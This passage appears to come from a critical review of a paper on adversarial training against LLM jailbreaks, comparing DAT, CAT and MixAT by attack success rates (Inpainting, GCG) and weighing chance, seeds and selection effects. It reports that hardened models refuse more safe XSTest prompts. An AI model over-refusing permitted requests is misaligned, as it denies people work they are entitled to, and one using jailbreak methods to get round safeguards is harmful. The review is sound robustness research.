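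All these adversarially trained models answer fewer safe prompts than the original Llama, which answered 165 of the 250. DAT and CAT each answered 49 fewer. Hu and colleagues point out that DAT can be tuned to comply almost as often as the original model and still be as robust as earlier adversarial training. But that experiment tested robustness only against Inpainting, which the earlier methods resisted on only 6% to 23% of requests. A version of DAT with nearly normal compliance may therefore resist Inpainting on few requests too.

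### Chance

On Llama, DAT's worst-case rate is 36% and MixAT's is 77%. The 41-point gap is about six standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28 to 54 points, so the choice of 100 requests can't plausibly explain it.

GCG succeeded on 8% of requests against DAT and 4% against MixAT, but this gap is little more than one standard error. A paired test wouldn't show a clear difference either. Even if all four requests broken on MixAT were among the eight broken on DAT, the models would differ on only four requests, and all four would favor the same model by chance one time in eight. The table therefore gives no good reason to think that DAT is worse than MixAT against GCG.

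The confidence interval accounts only for variation from the choice of requests. Hu and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so we don't know how much DAT's results vary between seeds. They also used preliminary tests that took less compute to decide which models to evaluate fully, which could favour DAT if they had more DAT models to choose from.

The paper's own figures give a rough idea of the variation. With 16 prompts per behaviour, Inpainting succeeded on 32% of requests in the main table but on 22% in the experiment on the number of prompts. The models in that experiment answered only about 40% of XSTest's safe prompts, so extra caution may explain part of the difference. A 10-point swing is small beside the 56-point gap between DAT and CAT on Inpainting, but it would be large enough to reorder the methods on the other attacks.

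### The strongest supported claim

MixAT did about as well as DAT or better on the four attacks that DAT's training prompts did not come from, so the evidence does not show that DAT is more robust than previous methods in general. The evidence for the narrower claim about diffusion prompts is much stronger. Adding them to CAT reduced the success of LLaDA's Inpainting attack on new requests from 88% to 32% on Llama and from 92% to 14% on Qwen, as measured by StrongREJECT. It did not further reduce Llama's compliance on XSTest, and it did not clearly weaken either model's resistance to the other four attacks. Since the effect is large and appeared on both base models, it probably comes from the method and not just from chance variation between checkpoints.
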